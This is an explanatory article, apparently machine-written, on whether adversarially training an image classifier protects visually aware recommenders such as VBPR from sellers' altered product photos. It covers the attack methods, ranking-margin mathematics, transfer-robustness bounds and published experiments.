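# Does defending an image classifier also protect the recommender built on its features?

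## How recommenders use product images, and how an altered image can gain rank

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large catalogue to show each user. Most recommenders work from records of past behaviour such as purchases, clicks and reviews. A visually aware recommender also uses the photo of each item, because people choose clothes partly by appearance. An image network converts the photo into a list of numbers, which the recommender uses to help score the item.

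Sellers can exploit a recommender's use of product images. On many marketplaces the seller uploads the photo, and computer-vision researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image network misclassify it. A well-tested remedy, adversarial training, makes image classifiers much harder to fool. Several groups, mostly between 2020 and 2023, tested whether a recommender is any safer when its image network is trained this way. The answer depends on what the recommender takes from the network.

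### From photo to ranked list

Suppose a seller uploads a photo of a pair of sandals. The file is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The shop runs the photo through a feature extractor, usually a classifier that someone else trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The classifier processes the photo layer by layer, and the last layer gives a label, such as "sandal". The recommender uses the output of a layer shortly before the last one, a list of numbers called the item's feature vector. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, used ResNet-50, a common network that produces a feature vector of 2,048 numbers per photo.

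The next component, the ranker, combines feature vectors with data on users. The standard ranker in these studies is VBPR, short for Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, built as an extension of matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short vector of learned numbers (latent factors) and predicts a good match where the two vectors line up. VBPR keeps that and adds the photo. Its score for user $u$ and item $i$ is

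$$\hat{x}_{u,i} = \alpha + \beta_u + \beta_i + \gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i + \theta_u^{\top}(\mathbf{E}f_i) + \beta'^{\top}f_i$$

The first three terms are a constant, a user bias for how generously the user scores items overall, and an item bias for how well the item does across users. The constant and the user bias are the same for every item, so they don't affect the order of one user's list. The product $\gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i$ measures how well the user and item match, as in ordinary matrix factorisation.

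The photo affects the score through the last two terms. In the first, $f_i$ is the feature vector, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a learned matrix that projects it down to a few visual dimensions (He and McAuley suggest about 20, from the 4,096 numbers their older extractor produced). The vector $\theta_u$ represents the user's taste along those dimensions. The final term, the visual bias, captures how users as a whole respond to an item's appearance. If an altered photo changes the feature vector by $\Delta f$ and nothing else changes, the score changes by $(\mathbf{E}^{\top}\theta_u + \beta')^{\top}\Delta f$, where $\mathbf{E}^{\top}\theta_u$ differs between users and $\beta'$ is the same for all of them.

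The ranker learns these numbers from behaviour, which raises a difficulty: a purchase history records what people wanted and is silent on what they disliked. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, proposed an objective that works with comparisons instead, and VBPR adopts it. Training draws a user, an item $i$ that the user chose, and an item $j$ with no recorded interaction, and then nudges the parameters so that $i$ scores above $j$. Over all such triples it maximises

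$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{u,i} - \hat{x}_{u,j}) - \lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the difference in scores to a value between 0 and 1, and the second term penalises large parameters. Under this objective, only the differences between scores matter, not their absolute levels.

Training VBPR does not change the extractor's weights. The ranker learns which directions in the existing feature space are associated with purchases. After training, the system scores every item a user has not yet interacted with, ranks the items by score, and shows the top few.

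### Why new items are the opening

Photos matter most when an item has little or no interaction data. A new item has no purchases from which to estimate its latent factors or bias, so its photo is the main thing that distinguishes it from other new items. Recommender research calls this the cold-start problem, and it is common. He and McAuley counted an item as cold if it had fewer than five interactions in the training data. Cold items made up around 60% of the test set for two Amazon collections and 80% for Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site where many items exist only once.

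They measured ranking quality by how often the ranker put an item the user chose above one the user had not touched, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding photos to the ranker raised the score for cold items from 0.528 to 0.681 on Amazon women's clothing and from 0.524 to 0.759 on Tradesy. Averaged over their four datasets, photos raised the score by more than 12% for all items and more than 28% for cold ones. The gain for phones and accessories was only 1.7% across all items, presumably because looks matter less there.

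A shop that relies on photos to recommend new items also relies on whoever supplies those photos. In *Adversarial Item Promotion*, Liu and Larson (2021) argue that merchants are the natural attackers, because merchants on marketplace sites write their own item descriptions, choose their own images, and profit directly from a higher rank. Older attacks on recommenders required fake user accounts with fake histories, whereas this one requires changing only one picture. Platforms are also too large, and their stock changes too quickly, for staff to inspect every upload.

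A shop could protect established items with little effort by forbidding sellers to change an item's image once the item has begun to collect interactions. The rule would not cover new items, so sellers could still use an altered image when they first list an item.

Liu and Larson's test set-up copies a common arrangement in industry. A first ranker, which uses only behaviour data, selects 1,000 candidate items for each user. The platform adds a new item to these so that users can start to notice it, and a visually aware ranker then ranks the whole set. The new item therefore competes with products that already suit the user well.

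Anelli and colleagues imagine a competitor who wants a whole category, such as sandals, to rank higher and uploads photos that the extractor misclassifies as running shoes, which the shop recommends far more often. They assume this attacker can see all recommendation lists, knows everything about the extractor, and can replace images on the shop's servers. An ordinary seller does not have this access to the lists or servers, but can learn about the extractor more easily because many shops use networks whose weights are public.

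### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered on purpose so that a model makes a mistake while people see little or no change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes an explanation for why such images exist. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of $n$ values by a small amount $\epsilon$, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour photo of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so the total can rise a lot even when each change is invisible. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

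The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. Papers usually state it on the 0–255 scale. A budget of 4 lets every value change by about 1.6% of that range, and a budget of 8 by about 3%. Anelli and colleagues used these two budgets. Liu and Larson tested small budgets too, but their default was 32, or 12.5%, at which the changes can become visible. A result at 32 therefore involves a much stronger attacker than a result at 4.

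One measure of how much an image has been altered is the largest change to any one pixel value, written $L_\infty$. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe two others, the number of pixels changed ($L_0$) and the straight-line distance between the original and altered images ($L_2$). They caution that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

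Three attacks recur in the recommender studies. All of them were designed for classifiers, and they differ in what they optimise.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets further from the correct label. FGSM treats the loss as linear near the original picture, finds the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and moves every value by the full budget in one step. To push the picture towards a particular label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead. FGSM was designed to be fast, and it often produces a much weaker attack than the budget allows.

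Projected gradient descent, or PGD, has the same goal but takes many small steps instead of relying on one straight-line guess. It recomputes the direction at each step and brings the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how good its solutions are by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients of the loss would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand that whole class of attacks.

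The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round. It has no fixed budget, and looks for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants. Formally it minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the picture $x$, the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two parts, and $f$ drops to zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the target label. In its basic form the attack gains nothing by pushing the picture further once the label has flipped. An optional setting demands extra confidence in the false label, but Anelli and colleagues left it at zero. The attack made its name against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image.

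### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train the network on adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form, as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches the set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes to a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ for the one that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss small on average. If the loss stays small under every permitted change, no attack within the budget can fool the classifier. In practice nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training approximates it with an attack such as PGD, and the protection depends on how close that attack comes to the worst case.

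How much adversarial training protects a network depends heavily on the attack used to make the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on FGSM images, and its error rate on new FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later work found that networks trained this way resist one-step attacks but fail against PGD. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting, though *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses FGSM training as a baseline. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images instead. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network labelled 46% of images correctly under a strong PGD attack, while an ordinary network gets essentially none right.

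PGD training is slow because each step of the inner attack needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calculates that training with $K$ steps takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, and *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives a similar figure of $K$ times. At the time, PGD training was impractical for most laboratories on a network the size of ResNet-50 with all of ImageNet.

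Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training avoids most of the computation by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the image. The pass that computes how to change the weights can also compute, with almost no extra work, how to change the image to raise the loss. Because one pass gives only one attack step, the method repeats each small batch of images $m$ times in a row so that the perturbation builds up, and it divides the number of passes through the whole dataset by $m$. The perturbation from one batch is the starting point for the next.

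On CIFAR-10, the free version with $m=8$ took 785 minutes to train, compared with 5,418 for seven-step PGD training, and was slightly more accurate under a 20-step PGD attack (46.8% compared with 45.8%). Both hardened networks were less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network (86.0% and 87.3%, compared with 95.0%). On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues reported 40% accuracy under PGD after two days of training on four GPUs. These figures are from 2019, but the method is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it to train its hardened networks, and *SORA* includes it among the methods it compares.

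Free adversarial training appears in the recommender experiments because it takes little compute. Anelli and colleagues took two ready-made hardened versions of ResNet-50, one from standard adversarial training and one from the free variant, both trained with a perturbation budget of 4. They replaced the ordinary feature extractor with each in turn.

### Two aims and two moments of attack

FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner in their usual form are label-aimed attacks. The attacker alters the image to change the classifier's label, hoping that this will also raise the product's rank. For example, altering a photo of sandals so that the classifier labels them as running shoes works only if the ranker also treats the image like one of running shoes.

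An attack aimed at ranking tries to raise an item's position without using a class label. An attacker with inside access to the ranker can optimise the image to raise the item's predicted score, summed over all users. Without that access, the attacker can pick an item that sells well and alter the new photo until its feature vector is close to the popular item's. This second method needs access to the feature extractor and a good guess about which item is popular. Both of Liu and Larson's attacks of this kind take small steps within a limit on how much the image can change, much as PGD does, so a ranking attack often uses a familiar optimiser with a different objective.

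Experiments also differ in when the altered picture is added. In a test-time attack, it is added after the ranker has been trained. For example, Liu and Larson kept 1,000 items out of training, then inserted each one twice, once with its original photo and once with the altered one, and compared the outcomes. In a training-time attack, the altered pictures are already in the catalogue when the ranker is trained. Anelli and colleagues trained each recommender on clean images, altered the photos of one category, and trained a new recommender on the result.

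In the test-time design, only the feature vector changes, so any change in rank comes from it. In the retraining design, the ranker's parameters change too, because the ranker now learns to associate the users who bought those sandals with the altered features. A shift in rank after retraining therefore combines the effects of the new features and the new parameters, and an item that rises under one design may not rise under the other.

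### Four ways to measure the damage

Attack success rate, measured on the classifier, is the share of altered images that receive the label the attacker wanted. Feature shift is the distance between an image's feature vectors before and after the attack. Anelli and colleagues report it as "feature loss", the mean of the squared differences. The other two measures come from the recommender's output. Prediction shift is the mean change in the attacked items' scores over all users, and hit ratio is how often those items appear in users' top-$K$ lists.

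In an invented example, a seller alters ten sandal photos, and the extractor's classifier labels seven of them "running shoe", so the success rate is 70%. One of the three photos still labeled "sandal" has a feature vector, simplified here to three numbers, of (1.0, 0.5, 2.0) before the attack and (1.3, 0.5, 1.6) afterwards. The differences are 0.3, 0 and −0.4, so the straight-line distance is 0.5 and the mean squared difference is about 0.083.

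The shop has four users and a trained VBPR ranker. Each user's visual weights are the sum $\mathbf{E}^{\top}\theta_u + \beta'$ from the formula above.

| User | Visual weights | Score before | Score after | Score needed for top five | In top five before | In top five after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | no | yes |
| B | (1, 0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | no | no |
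| C | (0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | no | no |
| D | (1, 2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | yes | yes |

The scores change by 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.1, so the prediction shift is 0.15. The hit ratio doubles, from one user in four to two in four. User C's score rises the most, but the item stays off C's list, while a smaller rise puts it on A's. Liu and Larson point out that even a negative average shift does not necessarily mean an attack failed, because sellers profit from an item's position in the list, not its score. Small hit ratios can matter too, since in their Amazon men's clothing data a rise of 0.01 in the top-five hit ratio puts an item in front of about 340 more users.

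Papers define the hit ratio in two ways. Liu and Larson measure the share of users who see a given item in their list. Anelli and colleagues measure the share of places in each user's list that go to the attacked category, averaged over users. The two papers' numbers are therefore on different scales.

The success rate counts the photo in the example as one of the seller's three failures, even though the photo gained a place on another user's list. Adversarial training is designed to reduce that success rate. Its loss compares the network's prediction for a picture with the correct label. The feature vector enters this loss only as an intermediate step in computing the prediction, but it is all the ranker receives. If adversarial training keeps a network's labels stable under attack, does it also keep the features stable enough to protect the ranking?

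## Why an image can keep its label and still move in the ranking

An item can rise in the ranking even if its image keeps the same label, because the rise depends on how the image's features changed and how strongly the ranker weights those changes.

### From feature shift to score change

When an attacker alters a photo after VBPR's training has finished, only the two visual terms of the score change. If the features of item $i$ move by $\Delta f$, the score for user $u$ therefore changes by

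$$\Delta\hat{x}_{u,i} = \theta_u^{\top}\mathbf{E}\,\Delta f + \beta'^{\top}\Delta f = w_u^{\top}\Delta f, \qquad w_u = \mathbf{E}^{\top}\theta_u + \beta'$$

The first term is the user's taste vector times the projection times the feature shift. The version of VBPR that Liu and Larson attacked has no visual bias $\beta'$, so the first term is the whole change in that version.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the change can be:

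$$|\Delta\hat{x}_{u,i}| \le \lVert w_u\rVert\,\lVert\Delta f\rVert \le \left(\lVert\mathbf{E}\rVert\,\lVert\theta_u\rVert+\lVert\beta'\rVert\right)\lVert\Delta f\rVert$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{E}\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the projection can stretch a vector. The score changes by the full $\lVert w_u\rVert\,\lVert\Delta f\rVert$ only when the shift points along $w_u$, and a shift at right angles to $w_u$ does not change it. In 2,048 dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given vector, so a shift in a random direction typically changes the score by about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 2%, of the maximum. In principle, an attacker who can steer the shift along $w_u$ can therefore get the same score change with a shift about 45 times shorter than a random one. Attacks aimed at a label probably fall between these cases, because pushing a sandal towards "running shoe" also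 tends to push it towards features that buyers of running shoes like.

### Two different margins

Neither a label nor a place in a list changes until the feature vector has moved far enough. For the label, the distance depends on the gap between class scores. The classifier's last layer gives class $j$ the score $z_j = v_j^{\top}f + b_j$, and the label is the class with the highest score. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a condition that guarantees the label. In this notation, label $y$ cannot change while

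$$\lVert\Delta f\rVert < \min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert v_y - v_j\rVert}$$

Their theorem concerns classifiers, but the same algebra gives a margin for a ranked list. Let $c_u$ be the score of the item in last place on user $u$'s top-$K$ list. If the other photos stay as they are, an item below that place cannot enter the list while

$$\lVert\Delta f\rVert < \frac{c_u - \hat{x}_{u,i}}{\lVert w_u\rVert}$$

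The class margin and the ranking margin are largely unrelated. The class margin comes from a last layer trained on ImageNet, and adversarial training tries to keep an attack from moving the image's features beyond that margin. The ranking margin depends on one user's tastes and on how well the rest of the catalogue suits that user, which the people who hardened the network didn't know.

A photo also has only one class margin, but it has a separate ranking margin for each of the shop's users. Liu and Larson's Amazon men's clothing data contain 34,244 users, so there are 34,244 cut-offs for a new item, and its seller gains a little with each one it crosses. Some of those ranking margins may be very small even when the class margin is wide.

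Only the ratio of the gap to the weights matters in the ranking margin. Multiplying every score by ten makes both ten times larger but leaves every list unchanged. For the same reason, an attack's prediction shift of, say, 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical gap to the cut-off.

### Feature movement that no class score registers

ResNet-50's last layer multiplies the 2,048 features by a matrix with 1,000 rows, one for each ImageNet class. The class scores can therefore depend on at most 1,000 independent directions in feature space. That leaves at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions in which the feature vector can move without changing any class score, so the label, the classifier's confidence and its loss all stay the same. Adding the same number to all 1,000 scores also leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the feature vector can move in at least 1,049 dimensions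 without changing the probabilities.

Adversarial training computes its loss from the classifier's class probabilities, so it does not directly penalize movement in feature dimensions that leave those probabilities unchanged. Attack success rate does not measure such movement either.

A ranker can respond to a feature shift that leaves the class scores unchanged. If $w_u$ pointed in a random direction, about 51% of its squared length (1,048 out of 2,048) would lie in the dimensions that don't affect the class scores. An attacker who kept the shift within those dimensions could still achieve about 72% (roughly the square root of 0.51) of the largest ranking score change possible for a shift of that length.

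A trained ranker's weights are not random, but VBPR's training method gives some reason to expect the same problem. At each training step, VBPR updates $\mathbf{E}$ and $\beta'$ using the difference between the feature vectors of an item the user chose and one the user did not. If both items are sandals, that difference describes what distinguishes them. A shop needs this information to recommend one sandal over another, but a classifier can recognise sandals without much of it.

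The dimension count proves that a stable label doesn't guarantee a stable score, but not that an attacker can change the score of a particular photo while keeping its label. The count describes the feature space, not the images an attacker can make. ResNet-50's features are averages of non-negative numbers, so they can't be negative. An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most 4 can reach only a small part of the space, and perhaps no permitted change to the photo would move the score without changing the label. VBPR also responds to at most 21 directions in the feature space, because it has 20 visual dimensions and a visual bias.

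### A small example in both directions

In a made-up example, a network has three features and two classes. The first feature is the score for "sandal" and the second is the score for "running shoe". One user's score for an item is twice the third feature, and the item needs a user score of at least 1.5 to appear on that user's list. The item's original photo has features (3, 1, 0.2), so the network labels it "sandal". The user's score for the item is 0.4, so it stays off the list.

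A seller alters the photo so that the features become (3, 1, 0.9). Neither class score changes, so the label is still "sandal". The item's score for the user rises from 0.4 to 1.8, which puts it on the list. This would be a failed attack under attack success rate, because the label did not change.

Another seller alters the same photo so that its features become (1, 3, 0.2). The label changes to "running shoe", so the attack counts as a full success against the classifier. The features moved by 2.83, about four times as far as the 0.7 in the previous case, but the user's score for the item is still 0.4, so the item does not rise in the ranking.

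By the formulas above, the label is safe against any shift shorter than $(3-1)/\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, but the list is safe only against shifts shorter than $(1.5-0.4)/2 = 0.55$. A defence that limits every shift to 1.0 therefore guarantees the label but leaves the list open to attack. Lowering the limit to 0.5 protects both, because the user's score can then reach at most 1.4, which is below 1.5.

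### If the whole feature vector stays still

That last case is the best argument for hardening the image network. If a defence guarantees that no permitted alteration moves the feature vector by more than $r$, no user's score for the item can rise by more than $\lVert w_u\rVert r$, whichever directions the ranker responds to and however much the attacker knows about it. The item can enter only those lists where it was already within $\lVert w_u\rVert r$ of the cut-off. The argument also works for non-linear rankers if their scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the feature shift. If $r$ is small enough, the 1,048 dimensions no longer matter, because the features barely move in any of them.

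Adversarial training could plausibly have this effect even though it is not designed to. All 2,048 features come from the same earlier layers. If training steadies the class scores by making those layers stop amplifying small pixel changes, it may steady the other feature directions too. Anelli and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the label shifted features much less in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. But those attacks did not search for the largest possible shift, so the results cannot establish the guarantee $r$.

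A shop needs a guarantee that pictures which look similar have similar features. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) mainly studies how accurate classifiers become when they reuse hardened features, but it also reports that a picture can be approximately reconstructed from these features by searching for an image whose features match. This suggests that pictures with similar features look similar, which is the converse of what the shop needs and is easy to mistake for it.

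### Hardened features in new classifiers

Researchers have tested hardened features most thoroughly by using them for new classification tasks. This set-up resembles a visually aware recommender in that someone else trains the network, its weights stay frozen, and a new component learns from clean data how to use the features.

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) first tested which parts of a hardened classifier hold its protection. They divided hardened classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes, into 17 blocks each. They then reset the last few blocks and retrained them on clean images. Resistance to PGD survived when they retrained only the final layers and dropped suddenly as they retrained more. They concluded that the protection lies mainly in the features, not the last layer.

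Next they froze the features and trained a new last layer for a different task, again on clean images only. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack aimed at the new labels.

| Features trained on | New task | Budget | Ordinary features: clean / attacked | Hardened features: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.1% / 0.0% | 72.1% / 17.7% |
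| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 8 | 71.4% / 0.0% | 58.5% / 15.9% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 90.5% / <0.1% | 88.3% / 22.7% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 72.8% / <0.1% | 68.9% / 15.2% |

The ImageNet rows are the most similar to the recommender experiments because they use a ResNet-50 hardened with free adversarial training. A new last layer still gained some protection, even though it responds to combinations of features that the original classes did not use. This is good evidence that hardening affects more than the original class scores.

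The protection is only partial. ResNet-50 networks hardened directly on the new task reached 53.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100 under the same kind of attack. Shafahi and colleagues note that the ImageNet network was about 27% accurate under attack, and that the CIFAR-10 classifier kept most of that accuracy. This comparison probably makes the transfer look more successful than it was, since finding the right label among ten is easier than among a thousand.

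Shafahi and colleagues also tried non-linear components, with up to five hidden layers on top of the frozen features. With ordinary features, five hidden layers seemed to raise accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 from zero to 6.6%. They suspected that the extra layers had only made the loss too flat for PGD to follow, and a Carlini–Wagner attack brought accuracy back to zero. With hardened features, the protection held under that attack too. A more complicated ranker therefore need not lose the protection of hardened features, but it can appear protected only because the attack used to test it is weak.

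Retraining the whole network on the new task is riskier. When Shafahi and colleagues did this with almost no penalty for changing the features, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose to 89.1% but accuracy under attack fell to 0.6%. With a stronger penalty, which kept the new features close to those of the hardened network, accuracy was 79.4% on clean images and 17.6% under attack. VBPR avoids this risk because its extractor stays frozen. Recommenders that train the image network together with the ranker could lose the hardening in the same way.

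### Bounds on what carries over

Nern and colleagues explain these results with a bound on the new task's loss. They consider a linear predictor with weight matrix $W$ on top of an extractor $g$, and a loss that changes at most $C$ times as fast as the predictor's outputs. For any set of $n$ pictures,

$$\text{attacked loss} - \text{clean loss} \;\le\; C\,L(W)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon}\lVert g(x_k+\delta)-g(x_k)\rVert$$

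Both losses are averages over the pictures, and $L(W)$ measures the size of the weights. The last factor, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, is the largest feature shift an attack can cause within the budget, averaged over the pictures. A more general version of the theorem covers pictures outside the sample, but it adds an error term and requires the loss to have an upper limit. The theorem makes no assumption about how the extractor was trained. It covers the usual classification loss and several regression losses, but not non-linear predictors.

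Nern and colleagues do not apply the bound to rankings, but part of it applies there too. The BPR objective depends on $\ln\sigma$ of a score difference, which never changes faster than the difference itself, and VBPR's visual terms are linear in the features. A small sensitivity score and small visual weights therefore limit how much an attack can worsen the BPR loss. This limit gives a shop little assurance, because an average over many pairs of items can barely change while one new product enters thousands of recommendation lists. The ranking margin for each user is more informative.

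Smaller weights also lower the bound. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in a classifier for CIFAR-10, the gap between its loss on clean and attacked images fell from 0.74 to 0.46. VBPR's training includes a similar penalty. In a ranker, however, smaller weights can also narrow the gaps between items' scores, so an attack may change the scores less but still reorder the items just as easily.

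Their experiments used two hardened networks, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, with a new linear layer for each task. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of landscapes and buildings).

| Hardened network | New task | Sensitivity score | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
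| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

The ImageNet network's sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet pictures. On Fashion-MNIST it was about 42 times higher, and the protection was lost entirely. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the pictures. They had enlarged 28 by 28 pixel images to the network's input size of 256 by 256, and the results looked little like its training data. Ordinary product photos are much closer to ImageNet, so a shop should not expect such a severe loss of protection. But product photos often show a single object on a plain white background, which is also unlike most of ImageNet, so the shop can't assume that the hardening still works on them.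 It can check by measuring the sensitivity score on its own catalogue, which requires no labels.

The class-margin condition was conservative. On Intel Image, 56.2% of the pictures met it with the ImageNet network, and all of them kept their labels under attack. Accuracy under attack was 85.3%, so many pictures that failed the condition kept their labels too. The ranking margin is based on the same inequality and would also be conservative, so an item that fails the test may still be safe.

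Fine-tuning cut the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%, much as Shafahi and colleagues had found, but raised the ImageNet network's accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST from zero to 63.5%. A shop that fine-tunes a hardened extractor on its own photos would therefore have to measure the protection again.

### Later work, from 2025 and 2026

More recent research tries to harden a model once for many tasks. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that a new classifier's loss under attack is at most its loss on clean images plus a term that grows with the adversarial contrastive loss. The contrastive loss is small when the features of a picture and its altered copy point in nearly the same direction, and the features of different pictures point in other directions. The result requires the classifier's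 loss to change at a limited rate as the features change. It matters here because it ties protection to the features, without using the original task's labels.

The bound could protect VBPR only if the features had a fixed length or there were a separate limit on how much their length can change. The contrastive loss compares features by the angle between them, so their length doesn't affect it. Doubling every number in a feature vector doesn't change its direction, but it doubles the photo's contribution to the VBPR score. Liu and colleagues prove their result for classification and do not discuss rankings.

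They also construct a case in which a network that cleans up images restores attacked pictures almost perfectly, yet the classifier that receives the restored pictures still has a large loss under attack. The tiny error that remains is enough to mislead it. A ranker with sensitive weights could fail in the same way.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) addresses a threat that many shops share. The attacker downloads a public image encoder and uses it to alter pictures so that they fool systems others have built on it. The defender has the same encoder but did not control its original training. The stated goal is to adjust the encoder once and keep it robust across many tasks. However, the attacks only try to make classifiers give wrong answers. A seller has to move an item up the list, and an encoder's resistance to misclassification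 does not measure how well it prevents that.

The strongest theoretical result so far comes from Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. The paper studies a simplified transformer that receives some labelled examples with each new input and adapts to the task without changing its weights. Kumano proves that, after adversarial training on many tasks, this model can approach the best possible accuracy under attack on new tasks, even though the examples are clean. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited data. However, the adversarially trained model can be less accurate on clean inputs and needs more examples.

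The proof depends on the new tasks closely resembling the old ones. In each task, the model must separate two clouds of normally distributed points, and tasks differ only by a random rotation of the clouds. If the attack is too small to cancel the difference between the clouds and the model has enough layers, training on many of these tasks prepares it for the rest. A recommender's task is further from what its feature extractor was trained to do. The extractor learned to tell sandals from running shoes, but the ranker has to work out which of several hundred sandals a particular person would buy.

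## Adversarially trained image networks under three recommenders

A group at the Polytechnic University of Bari ran the most direct test of whether hardening the image network protects a recommender. The work appeared as a preprint in 2020, a conference paper in July 2021 and a thesis chapter in December 2021. The group concluded that hardening does not guarantee protection. That conclusion is fair, but the experiments don't show that hardening fails. On the largest data set, the hardened systems' results changed by about the same amount under every attack, and results for products with unaltered photos changed too.

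### The attack before the defence

In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) had already tested how attacks aimed at an image's label affect recommendations. They took a category that the recommender rarely showed, such as socks, and altered its photos so that the image network misclassified them as a popular category, such as running shoes. They used FGSM and PGD on two fashion data sets and two recommenders, VBPR and AMR (Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation). In *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2018) built AMR by training a version of VBPR to withstand small changes to its visual input.

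The code that Di Noia and colleagues published runs in two rounds. The first extracts labels and features from the original photos and generates recommendations, which the experimenter uses to pick a rarely recommended category and a popular one. The second repeats both steps with the altered photos. The recommendation lists changed as the attacker wanted, though people would still see the same products in the photos. The attacker needs the extractor's weights and a rough idea of which categories the shop recommends most, but doesn't need access to the ranker.

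Di Noia and colleagues did not defend the extractor. The 2020 preprint, by the same three researchers and Vito Walter Anelli, used the same attack and added adversarially trained extractors.

### One clean model, then a new model for each attack

Anelli and colleagues combined three versions of ResNet-50 (ordinary, adversarially trained and free adversarially trained) with three recommenders: VBPR, AMR and a factorisation machine, which is a general-purpose model that learns short vectors for its inputs and was not designed for images. They tested each pair on six sets of photos: the originals, FGSM and PGD images at budgets of 4 and 8, and Carlini–Wagner images. This gave 54 combinations on each of three data sets.

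The largest data set, Amazon Men, has 24,379 users, 7,371 products and 89,020 recorded interactions. Amazon Women has 2,981 products and Tradesy has 1,670. The researchers removed users and products with few interactions, using a threshold of five for Amazon Men and ten for the other two. After this filtering, the average product in Amazon Men had about 12 interactions. The experiments therefore cover established products but not new listings, where a ranker depends most on the photo.

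In each data set the attacker promoted a category that the clean recommenders showed about a quarter as often as the target category.

| Data set | Attacked category | Places in a top-50 list | Category the attacker imitates | Places in a top-50 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | Sandals | 1.0 | Running shoes | 4.8 |
| Amazon Women | Jerseys and T-shirts | 1.3 | Brassieres | 4.3 |
| Tradesy | Suits | 0.9 | Trench coats | 3.7 |

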